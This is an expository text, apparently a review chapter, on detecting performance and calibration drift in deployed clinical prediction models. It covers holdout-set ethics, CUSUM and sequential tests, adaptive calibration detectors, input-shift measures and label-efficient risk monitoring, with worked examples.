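A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen holdout size, the total number of preventable events grows no faster than about N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population eight times as large would then have about four times as many preventable events, rather than the eight times as many expected with a score that remains biased. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that more accurate scores lead to better prevention.

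Some researchers argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, because it spreads the harm of inaccurate scores across all patients. But this argument concerns total harm, and a doctor also has a duty to the patient whose score is withheld. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that randomized trials are usually justified by genuine uncertainty about which option is better, and that this justification does not apply once a hospital knows that the scores help.

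Asking for consent only partly solves the problem. Volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the next model, and they could still come to harm. Withholding scores from whole hospitals would give everyone in the same hospital equal care, but care would then depend on where a patient lives.

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout set could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors have time to assess these patients in other ways, and the score is only a small part of their decisions. For Epic's sepsis model, they consider withholding scores a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because a missed warning could be fatal within hours. They acknowledge that inaccurate scores tend to do the most harm in the settings where withholding scores is most dangerous.

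## Monitoring a model once outcomes are known

Few hospitals are likely to withhold scores from some of their patients, so most have to judge a model by the outcomes of ordinary care. A monitor does this repeatedly by matching each prediction to its outcome, calculating a measure such as the O:E ratio, comparing the result with a reference value, and triggering an alarm when the difference meets a fixed rule.

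The matching is easy to get wrong. Suppose coders have finished the records of only 80% of last week's patients, and the software treats everyone else as having had no event. A perfectly calibrated model will then have an O:E ratio of about 0.8. A monitor should therefore include only patients whose outcomes are complete.

The choice of reference value also affects which errors trigger an alarm. If a model has overestimated risk by 10% since the hospital installed it, comparing observed events with its raw predictions will eventually trigger an alarm for this old error. A hospital that wants alarms only for new errors can first multiply the predicted number of events by the O:E ratio from the reference period.

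### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measure over time and triggers an alarm when the measure crosses a limit, often three standard deviations from the expected value. Suppose a model predicts 10 events a week. If weekly counts vary only by chance, following a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. The upper limit is then about 19.5, so 20 or more events in a week trigger an alarm.

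With a correct model, the weekly count reaches 20 about once in 290 weeks. But the chart uses each week's count separately, so it is slow to detect small errors. If the true rate rises to 13 events a week, it will take 23 weeks on average before a weekly count reaches 20.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + observed − expected − k)

The sum S starts at 0 and triggers an alarm when it reaches a limit h. The allowance k is the weekly excess that the hospital is willing to ignore. With 10 expected and 13 observed events a week, k = 1.5 and h = 6, the alarm comes in week 4:

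| Week | Observed − expected − k | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

Because S cannot fall below 0, a run of good weeks cannot hide later bad ones, as it can in a yearly average. The expected count also changes with the patients. If sicker patients arrive and the model correctly predicts 15 events a week, 15 events will not raise S.

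This sum detects only underestimated risk. To detect overestimates, a hospital needs a second sum that adds expected − observed − k. The second sum is at least as important, because EuroSCORE and the veterans' kidney-injury models all drifted toward overestimating risk. A fall in events can also mean alerts are preventing them, so an alarm from the second sum does not prove the model is wrong.

Real counts vary from week to week rather than staying at 13, and chance can push the sum over its limit, h, even when the model is correct. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but also delays true alarms. The table gives approximate averages for Poisson counts, with k = 1.5 for each CUSUM.

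| Alarm rule | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise from 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 26 | 4 |
| CUSUM, h = 9 | 68 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 14 | 295 | 9 or 10 |
| Control chart, 20 or more events | 290 | 23 |

The limit of 6 in the worked example would therefore produce about two false alarms a year. With a limit of 14, the CUSUM has about as few false alarms as the control chart but detects the rise in less than half the time the chart takes. Outbreaks make counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, so a real hospital should expect more false alarms than in this example.

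The speed of detection depends as much on the number of events as on the rule. A hospital with a third as many events could run the same chart every three weeks, but it would take three times as long to detect the same percentage error.

Statisticians call the average time until an alarm the average run length. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) derive an approximate formula for the average run length of a chart that follows outcomes in continuous time. They built the chart to check the quality of care and tried it on the Dutch register of joint replacements, where a failure may come years after the operation. Delayed outcomes are also a problem when monitoring a long-term risk model, because a weekly chart has to wait until each patient's follow-up ends.

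A hospital cannot safely copy its alarm limit from somewhere else. Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM to monitor differences in error rates between groups of synthetic patients. At one limit, it caught 40 of 48 shifts and gave 27 false alarms. These results depended much more on the simulated cohort than on the disease. Seven of the eight missed shifts were in cohorts that had no false alarms. A limit that suited one cohort was too sensitive for some and not sensitive enough for others.

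### Testing every week

Some monitors instead run an ordinary significance test each week. At the 5% level, a test has a 95% chance of giving no false alarm when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

A hospital with a perfectly stable model would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and would get two or three on average.

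The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving about 0.1% for each week. However, it makes real changes much harder to detect. In the example with 10 expected events, an uncorrected one-sided test flags any week with 16 or more. If the true rate rises to 13, about 24% of weeks will reach that number. After the correction, the test flags only weeks with 22 or more, which 1.4% of weeks will reach, so detection takes about 70 weeks on average. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* reports that, in tests of monitors for a model's inputs, the correction reduced false alarms but often made the monitors miss more real changes.

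Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm however often the hospital looks. One type works like a series of bets against the model. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each week it multiplies the stake by the probability of the observed count if the true rate is 13, divided by the probability of that count if the rate is 10, as the model predicts. For a count of x, this factor is

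(13/10)^x × e^(−3)

If the model is right, the factor averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check every week for years with a total false-alarm risk of no more than 5%. With 13 events a week, the factor is 1.51 and the stake passes 20 in week 8, four weeks after the CUSUM with a limit of 6 raises an alarm.

The two methods are closely related because the logarithm of the weekly factor, 0.262 × (observed − 11.43), is almost proportional to the CUSUM's weekly step, observed − 11.5. But the stake keeps shrinking in good weeks, while the CUSUM can't fall below 0. After 20 weeks with exactly 10 events each, the stake would be about 0.0005. If the rate then rose to 13 events a week, the alarm would take another 26 weeks.

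*What Changed?* (2026) describes a version of the betting test that restarts the bets so that old data do not delay an alarm. On artificial data streams, not hospital data, a betting test gave no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect changes. In the same work, ordinary tests repeated on every block of data gave confident but nearly random alarms in borderline cases.

Other methods keep the CUSUM but set its limit more carefully. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, show that the usual formulas for a fixed limit can produce a false-alarm rate far from the intended one, and they set the limit by simulation instead. Feng and colleagues recalculate the limit as data arrive, which controls the false-alarm rate even if developers keep updating the model or doctors change how they respond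 to it.

### A calibration curve that moves with each patient

A CUSUM of observed minus expected events, like the O:E ratio, misses errors that cancel out. In 2020, Sharon Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt published a detector that tracks the whole calibration curve and works with any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Davis's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, had already described its components.

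The first part is a calibration curve that changes a little after each patient. In its simplest form, the curve has an intercept α and a slope β:

logit c(p) = α + β logit(p)

Here p is the model's prediction and c(p) is the event rate that recent patients suggest for it. The curve can start at α = 0 and β = 1, which means perfect calibration. When a patient's outcome y arrives, as 1 or 0, the software takes a small step of size η toward it:

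α ← α + η (y − c(p))

β ← β + η (y − c(p)) logit(p)

If η is 0.01 and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% does not have the event, the curve's value at 20% drops to about 19.9%. If the patient does have the event, it rises to about 20.4%. When one in five such patients has the event, the many small drops and the few larger rises cancel out, and the curve stays where it is. If only one in ten does, the curve drifts down toward 10%. The detector also uses the Adam method to adjust the step size, because steps that are too large make the curve follow chance fluctuations and steps that are too small make it lag behind real changes.

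The detector then measures each prediction's distance from the current curve. If the model predicts 20% and the curve is at 14%, the error is 6 percentage points. The errors, one per patient, go in sequence to the second part, an adaptive window called ADWIN.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and lengthens it while their average is stable. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version, which triggers an alarm only if the newer average is higher by more than chance would explain, so improvements in calibration don't trigger one.

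When the detector raises an alarm, it discards the older part of the window and keeps the newer part for updating the model. For instance, the average error might be 0.01 for the first 8,500 patients in a window and 0.04 for the last 1,500. The detector would split the window near patient 8,500, and the hospital could update the model on roughly the last 1,500 patients. This is more useful than an alarm alone, because an analyst who updated the model on the past year's data might include many months from before the change.

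Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes the detector as highly accurate in a variety of tests on simulated data. In those simulations, the windows it returned consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began. One likely reason is that the curve moves only after some new patients are added, so the error rises shortly after the drift starts. The detector also found calibration drift in case studies, but its accuracy is harder to judge there because the exact start of the drift is known only in simulations.

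Davis and colleagues ran a longer trial of the detector on real records in the study of surgery at US veterans' hospitals, applying it to three random forest models from 2014 to 2023. After each alarm, they used a separate statistical test to decide whether to keep the model unchanged or apply one of three kinds of recalibration.

| Model | Recalibrations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 |
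| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) |

There may have been more alarms than recalibrations, because the test could result in keeping the current model. The readmission model needed the most recalibrations, which fits the fall in the readmission rate from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 9.3% would have ended with an O:E ratio of about 0.78.

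All three models needed recalibration in their first year of use, which may reflect poor calibration from the start more than any change in patients. On the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% more cases than occurred.

The recalibrations kept the death and pneumonia models' calibration stable but did not restore their accuracy, which had also declined. The readmission model's calibration and accuracy both improved, but it then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

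Vanderbilt's researchers argue for updating models when an alarm goes off rather than on a fixed schedule, which they consider inefficient and sometimes harmful. The veterans' results partly support them. A yearly schedule would have meant ten updates for the death model, which needed two, and only one update in 2020 for the readmission and pneumonia models, which each needed two. But the detector's data included about 1,550 deaths a year. A single hospital would have far fewer, so its curve would take longer to move.

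A simpler alternative is to update the model on a fixed window of recent patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients hospitalized with COVID-19, a number the researchers chose partly with sample-size formulas.

### Has the data changed, or the performance?

Dolin and colleagues prefer to monitor a model with a series of formal tests rather than a chart. A hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a stated margin. If it has, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects their outcomes to recalibrate the model.

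Dolin and colleagues offer two versions of the performance test. One compares the model with its own past performance, and the other checks whether it still meets a minimum standard. Suppose a hospital requires the model to detect at least 80% of cases and tolerates a drop of up to five percentage points. A drop from 90% to 82% fails the first test but passes the second, while a drop from 81% to 79% does the reverse. A hospital probably needs both tests, since each can miss a decline that the other detects.

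Another proposed test checks whether a model's errors have moved from some patients to others. It labels each prediction correct or incorrect, then checks whether the joint distribution of patient features and correctness has changed. For example, a model's overall accuracy may stay at 90% while its errors shift from younger patients to nursing home residents. The test could detect this shift, but it needs a lot of data when there are many features.

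Once outcomes are available, it seems safer to test performance whether or not the data tests find a shift, and to use the data tests to look for a cause. A change spread over hundreds of features can be too faint for a general test of the data to detect, even when the resulting drop in performance is easy to see in one number. A hospital that tested performance only after finding a data shift would miss that drop.

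Formal tests give explicit error rates, which Dolin and colleagues see as their main advantage over the alternatives. Models that learn continuously need a steady supply of outcomes and are hard to audit because they keep changing. Bayesian change-point methods estimate when a change happened, but they depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. However, an ordinary test's error rates hold only for a single use, so a hospital that repeats the test every week needs a sequential version. Dolin and colleagues also point to methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once.

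The best test also depends on what has changed. Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues simulated patients from data on deaths after lung transplants and compared two ways to detect a change. Calibration regression estimates the calibration intercept and slope on recent patients and tests whether the intercept differs from 0 and the slope from 1. The direct approach refits the whole model and compares the new weights with the original ones.

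Calibration regression tended to detect changes sooner, and more of its alarms were correct. The researchers suggest using it when the overall event rate may have changed, and the direct approach when a predictor's weight may have changed. The second suggestion is plausible because a change in the weight of one of ten predictors may barely affect the calibration slope. Neither method did well when the event rate and a predictor's weight changed together, as often happens in hospitals.

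### How many hospitals monitor their models

A national survey suggests that most US hospitals with predictive models check at least some of them after installation. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored models after implementation, including 58% that had done so for all or most of their models and about 20% for only some or a few. Another 18% answered "don't know," which leaves about 3% that said they had checked none.

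The survey probably overstates how closely hospitals monitor their models. The researchers asked what share of models each hospital had evaluated on its own data, so a single check a month after installation would count. They did not ask how often hospitals repeated the check or what they measured. About half of the hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for differences between respondents and non-respondents.

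Hospitals with fewer resources were less likely to have checked all or most of their models. The share that had done so was 38% among independent hospitals and 62% among those in a multi-hospital system. It was 47% among critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and 61% among other hospitals.

Dolin and colleagues cite a much lower figure, with only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) including a plan for surveillance after deployment. The two figures are compatible because one measures what hospitals have done at least once and the other measures what manufacturers have planned. Neither shows how many models have a working monitor with an alarm rule. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

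Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, gives two likely reasons. The FDA and European authorities encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline, and many health systems lack the staff and software to monitor models routinely.

### Which measure to watch

For monitoring, Kopanitsa recommends a rolling calibration slope or intercept and warns against relying only on AUROC or the number of alerts. Applying calibration, AUROC and alert rates to the invented examples shows why. The alert rates use a threshold of 10% for the flu and lactate models and 40% for the hospital with risks of 10%, 30% and 50%.

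| Change | AUROC | Calibration | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu becomes four times as common | Stays at 0.85 | O:E rises from 1 to 2.5 | Rises from 13.5% to 24% |
| Better treatment halves everyone's odds | 0.73 to 0.72 | O:E falls from 1 to 0.63 | Same |
| Software fault halves every prediction | Stays at 0.83 | O:E rises from 1 to 2 | Falls from three patients in seven to none |
| Features become less informative | 0.73 to 0.59 | O:E stays at 1, slope falls to 0.33 | Same |
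| Every patient gets a lactate test | 0.80 to 0.50 | O:E falls from 1 to 0.23 | Rises from 16% to 100% |
| Patients become more alike, model still correct | 0.73 to 0.59 | Same | Falls from 40% to 10% |

If the hospital tracks both the O:E ratio and the slope, calibration is the only one of the three measures that detects all five errors and is unaffected by the harmless change in the last row. AUROC misses the flu season and the software fault, while the alert rate misses the better treatment and the less informative features.

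Monitoring should include alert counts as well as calibration. At hospital M in the study by Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, sepsis alerts rose by almost half while the calibration errors showed no clear trend. Staff would have noticed the extra alerts long before a change in the calibration curve. Counting alerts also takes almost no effort, and the count is available the same day.

AUROC is the slowest of the three to detect a change. A hospital with 10 events a week has 130 in a quarter. If its model's AUROC is about 0.85, only a drop of about 0.06 or more from one quarter to the next would be significant. A CUSUM with a limit of 9 would detect a 30% rise in events in about six weeks. AUROC is still worth calculating once or twice a year, because a loss of ranking ability is harder to repair than a calibration error.

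Any delay in recording outcomes adds to these times. If a model predicts death within 90 days, a CUSUM that needs six weeks of outcomes will trigger its alarm about 19 weeks after the change.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested such delays with a simulated mental-health model and an alarm set to go off if precision fell by more than 5%. With a one-week delay, the alarm went off several steps late (each step was about 1.7 days). With a one-month delay, it never went off, but the simulation lasted only about 34 days, which left almost no time for an alarm.

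An earlier outcome can sometimes be used in place of the one a model predicts. Dolin and colleagues mention using readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. But the relationship between the two can also change. If a new clinic saw patients only for their first month at home, the 30-day rate would fall, and monitoring it would not detect readmissions that had only moved to the second month.

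## Monitoring a model before outcomes are known

A hospital that uses 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission still waits a month. Other outcomes take much longer to learn, because the event may still be in the future or may have happened already but require someone to read the patient's chart to establish it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives six-month mortality as an example of the first problem and manually labeled outcomes as an example of the second.

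A model's inputs and predictions are available the day it runs. If a software fault on January 2 stopped laboratory results from reaching a six-month mortality model, a count of missing results would reveal the problem on January 3, rather than in July when outcomes became available.

Before most outcomes are known, researchers monitor a model by comparing new inputs or predictions with old ones, estimating performance from the model's own probabilities, or combining many machine-estimated outcomes with a few that people have verified.

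### Comparing new patients with old ones

The population stability index (PSI), a measure popular in credit scoring, compares one feature at a time. An analyst divides the feature into bins, often ten, and finds the share of patients in each bin during the reference period (rᵢ) and now (aᵢ). Then

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ) ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

PSI is 0 when the shares match and grows as they diverge. By a common rule of thumb, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 means a moderate shift, and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

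The same formula works for predictions. The flu model makes only two different predictions, and the share of patients with the higher one grows from 13.5% in October to 24% in January, so

PSI = (0.24 − 0.135) ln(0.24/0.135) + (0.76 − 0.865) ln(0.76/0.865) ≈ 0.07

January has two and a half times as many flu cases as the model predicts, even though little has changed by the rule of thumb.

The rule can also raise an alarm before a model has declined. At the hospital in Perth, Williams and colleagues found a PSI above 0.25 for patients' main complaint in all but one of 24 quarters. In 2018, the first of those six years, the admission model still did about as well as versions retrained on newer data. It got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022. Because the PSI was above 0.25 almost the whole time, it could not show when the decline began.

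PSI is also unreliable in small samples. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, using a PSI of 0.2 as the alarm limit. Each day's records came from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

With ten bins and n records, chance alone produces a PSI of about 9/n on average, which is 0.18 for 50 records. With many features, at least one will exceed 0.2 nearly every day. A small emergency department would do better to pool at least a week's patients.

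The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, takes sample size into account. It gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30. This is lower than expected, since a test at the 5% level should give one or two false alarms in 30 days even for a single feature. The detailed results also show identical false-alarm counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, which contradicts the paper's summary that the correction reduced them.

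Checking features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. Two other methods compare whole records. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that scores the similarity of two records from nearly 0 for very different patients to 1 for identical ones:

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If old and new patients come from the same distribution, they are as similar across the two groups as within them, and the distance is about 0. If the average similarity is 0.50 within each group but 0.45 between them, the distance is 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this distance, an analyst shuffles all the records into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this, say, 999 times. If nine shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

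The other method is to train a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones, as the researchers in Perth did, and calculate its AUROC. An analyst can also use the classifier's weights to identify which features may have changed and investigate those first.

Comparing whole records can be less sensitive than testing each feature separately, because a large change in one feature can be obscured by many that haven't changed. In a second census experiment, ages gradually rose by up to 20 years while the other 13 features stayed the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and the classifier on up to 46%, but MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing.

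### What input tests miss, and what they exaggerate

No refinement of these methods can remove their main limitation. Let T be any statistic calculated from n patients' inputs, with an alarm when T exceeds c. If P(X) stays the same, then

P_new(T(X₁, …, Xₙ) > c) = P_old(T(X₁, …, Xₙ) > c) = α

because T depends on nothing except the inputs. The chance of an alarm is still the false-alarm rate α, however much P(Y|X) has changed. Comparing predictions does not help, because each prediction f(X) is itself calculated from X.

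Something similar happened with EuroSCORE in UK heart-surgery patients aged 80 or older. Their actual mortality halved while their predicted mortality barely changed, so monitoring the predictions would have revealed very little.

Too much data can cause the reverse error, in which a test flags a shift too small to matter. Suppose patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the mean age rises by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. With 1,000 patients in each period, the difference is about 0.2 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 100,000, it is 2.2 standard errors and statistically significant. With five million, about as many as the US veterans' risk score covers, it is nearly 16. In all three cases the shift is real but would hardly matter to any model.

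An input monitor can correctly detect a change that has little effect on a model's predictions. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, uses a model of hospitalization risk to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's input monitor detected a change in the values of LDH, a blood enzyme that rises with tissue damage. Researchers then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the change. By 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the risk scores of about 1% of patients by more than one percentage point. The change was worth correcting, but it would have affected few patients' priority for follow-up.

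Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created shifts that they knew to be harmless in two neural networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and a final layer turns that list into probabilities. The researchers changed the representations only in directions that have no effect on the final layer, so every output stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A kernel test on the representations raised an alarm in all six experiments, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

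They also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The representation test detected 97% of these alterations and the output test 52%. On unaltered images, each gave three false alarms in 60 tests. But detection did not imply harm, since expected calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration.

The best signal for predicting harm depended on the kind of harm. The change in average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, with less than half the error of assuming an average amount of harm. It predicted the loss in AUROC less accurately than that assumption did, and the representation test predicted this loss best. Both networks had AUROCs below the 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance. But two better networks reproduced the result with harmless shifts, so poor model performance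 is unlikely to explain that result.

The same shift can also improve a model's performance for some patients and worsen it for others. In the Toronto study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, moving a model to academic hospitals lowered AUROC among older patients but raised it among younger ones. A single alarm for the whole hospital would not distinguish the two effects.

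### Do input shifts track performance?

Fernández-Narro and colleagues (2025) also tested whether input shifts were linked to model performance, using their yearly mortality models from the Boston hospital whose records form the public database MIMIC-IV. They measured the shifts as the difference in patients' data between years, without using the models.

The researchers reduced 61 features to three summary dimensions and estimated how each year's patients were distributed across them. They then used a clustering method to sort the 12 years into two groups, each made up of years with similar data. They grouped the years again by the models' results and used Fisher's exact test to check whether the two groupings matched.

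| Grouping | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| By patients' data | 2008–2014 | 2015–2019 |
| By recall of the random forests | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |

The groupings agree on 11 of the 12 years. Across two model types, six performance measures and two clustering methods, the p-value was 0.02 or 0.03 in 23 of 24 comparisons and 0.08 in the other.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but they are consecutive, and both groupings split them into earlier and later years. Even if the data had changed after 2014 and performance after 2012, the p-value would still have been about 0.03. In effect, the study contains only one event, the switch to new diagnosis codes, which showed up in both the data and the models' performance.

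It's also impossible to tell from one event how often such a monitor would raise a false alarm. The researchers grouped the years using data from all 12, whereas a hospital in 2015 would have had to recognize the break without the four years that followed. The method seems more useful for deciding which years to train on than for triggering alarms, although the researchers call it an early indicator of changes in performance.

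The same group has since turned the method into free software, which Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) describe in *dashi*. It compares two periods' distributions, P and Q, by their Jensen–Shannon distance:

JS(P, Q) = √[½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)], with D(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

M is the average of P and Q. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It is 0.11 between the flu model's October and January predictions. The software draws each month or year as a point on a map, with similar periods close together. A sudden change appears as a gap between points, a gradual change as a trail, and a seasonal pattern as a loop. A separate table shows how well a model trained on each period performs on the others.

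The researchers applied it to notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. The map showed a sharp break at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and the way it stored information. Models trained only on the earliest calls did worst on later ones, so in this case a visible shift did coincide with poor performance.

But the map also showed a noticeable change in March 2020, and every model did unusually well on that year's calls. The researchers suggest that lockdown reduced the variety of emergencies, which made life-threatening ones easier to pick out. An alarm that month would have detected a real change in the data, even though the models' performance had not declined.

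The software can also track P(X|Y), the distribution of patient records among those with and without the event. In a simulated set of 96,000 pregnancies, this revealed two years in which many women with normal blood sugar were wrongly diagnosed with gestational diabetes. This analysis requires outcomes, so it belongs to a later stage of monitoring.

### Estimating performance from the model's own probabilities

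If a model is well calibrated, its predictions already contain an estimate of its performance, because the predicted risks in any group add up to the number of events to expect. An analyst can therefore estimate

precision = (sum of p over flagged patients) / (number of flagged patients)

recall = (sum of p over flagged patients) / (sum of p over all patients)

The model-based AUROC is an estimate of the same kind. The approach works when the mix of patients changes but the predicted risks remain correct.

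It fails when calibration has drifted. Applied to 1,000 of the flu model's patients in January, it gives these results:

| | Estimated from predictions | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flu cases | 80 | 200 |
| Precision | 30% | 67% |
| Recall | 89% | 80% |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the most serious problem. The method uses the sum of the predictions as its estimate of the number of events, so its estimated O:E ratio is always 1. The method cannot detect calibration drift because it assumes there is none. The model-based AUROC fails in the same way when a model's features become less informative.

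*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research on real data in which calibration worsened under distribution shift, even where accuracy partly held up, and confidence-based accuracy estimates became less reliable. Even a pure covariate shift can worsen calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one population often give unreliable probabilities in another.

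Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, try to improve the model's probabilities before using them to estimate performance. Their tool corrects overconfidence separately for each class, because rare classes otherwise distort the correction, and then combines several corrected scores. This should help with a model that was overconfident from the start. But any such correction has to be learned from patients with known outcomes, so it can't account for a change that those outcomes don't yet reflect.

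### Reproducing a shift on older patients

Another way to estimate current performance is to make older patients, whose outcomes are known, resemble the current ones. The usual technique, importance weighting, gives each older patient the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose patients over 80 have gone from 10% to 20% of all patients. Each earlier record of a patient over 80 gets a weight of 2, and each of the remaining earlier records gets 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the model was wrong about 20% of patients over 80 and 10% of everyone else, its estimated error rate rises from 11% to 12%.

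This assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed, which can be false even when patients and treatments are the same. Suppose a link between two databases fails and half of all lactate tests disappear from the records. The patients are as ill as before, but weighting treats those with missing results as patients whose doctors did not order the test, and who are therefore less likely to have sepsis.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting error for a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. It compared importance weighting with assuming that the model's F1 score had not changed.

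| What changed | Error in F1, assuming no change | Error in F1, importance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Failed link between databases | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Weighting was excellent for the change in behavior. For the fault, it was worse than doing nothing.

One alternative is to reproduce each kind of change separately in older records whose outcomes are known. Software logs show which faults have occurred and how many records they affect. An analyst damages the older records in the same way, for instance by deleting a feature from half of them, and then weights them to match current customers, using only features that the fault did not touch. The analyst runs the model on these records and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. A second run without the damage gives an estimate of how much performance a repair would recover.

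In tests with missing data, this method's average error in estimating the music model's AUROC was 0.055, compared with 0.071 for weighting alone and 0.151 for assuming no change. It also improved the average estimate across 12 other prediction tasks, but by smaller amounts. The researchers created the faults and, in most tests, assumed that the logs had recorded every one. The method would probably be less accurate in a hospital, where the logs may not show that an abnormal-result flag arrived a day late.

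A 12-week simulation with the music model shows the method's uses and limits. Several faults overlapped, and outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a failed link affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have helped little, and the tests correctly identified a change in how the system coded payments as the more important problem. In week 8, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The cancellation rate had almost doubled since the week before, and nothing in the logs or the unaffected features reproduced the effect.

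### Adding a few verified outcomes

A hospital needs some outcomes to detect a change in P(Y|X), but it may not need many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines many machine-estimated outcomes with a few verified ones. In the title, "risk" is the statistical term for a model's average loss, such as its error rate or Brier score.

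In each period, there are n patients with a verified outcome y and N patients without one. A second model, such as a language model that reads discharge notes, estimates an outcome ỹ for everyone. If ℓ is the loss and f(x) is the prediction of the model under test, the estimated average loss is

R̂ = (η/N) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xⱼ), ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − η ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)]

Here j indexes the unverified patients, i indexes the verified ones, and η sets how heavily the estimate relies on the second model. The first sum is the loss estimated using the second model. The second sum corrects it using the difference between verified and estimated losses in patients who have both.

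Suppose a language model reads the notes of 900 patients and labels a sepsis model's predictions wrong for 12% of them. Doctors review the charts of 100 other patients chosen at random and label 16 of the predictions wrong. The language model labels 11 wrong for the same 100 patients. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 16% − 11%, or 17%.

The language model can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate, because the two terms that contain ỹ cancel out on average, leaving the loss according to verified outcomes. An accurate language model makes the estimate more precise. If 10 of the 11 errors it found were among the doctors' 16, the standard error falls from 3.7 percentage points with the charts alone to 2.8. Doctors would have to review about 170 charts to get the same precision without the language model.

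To decide when to raise an alarm, the monitor calculates an upper limit for the loss in the reference period and a lower limit for the average loss since then. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerated amount. If δ_S is the permitted chance that the first limit is wrong, and δ_T the permitted chance that the second is ever wrong, then

P(a false alarm ever occurs) ≤ δ_S + δ_T

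This holds no matter how often the hospital checks or how accurate the second model is. However, the verified patients must be a random sample of all patients in the period, and the hospital must choose η using only earlier data.

The researchers tested the monitor on image recognition and question answering, but not on a hospital risk model. They allowed a generous total false-alarm risk of 25% and gave the monitor one verified and 15 unverified cases at each step.

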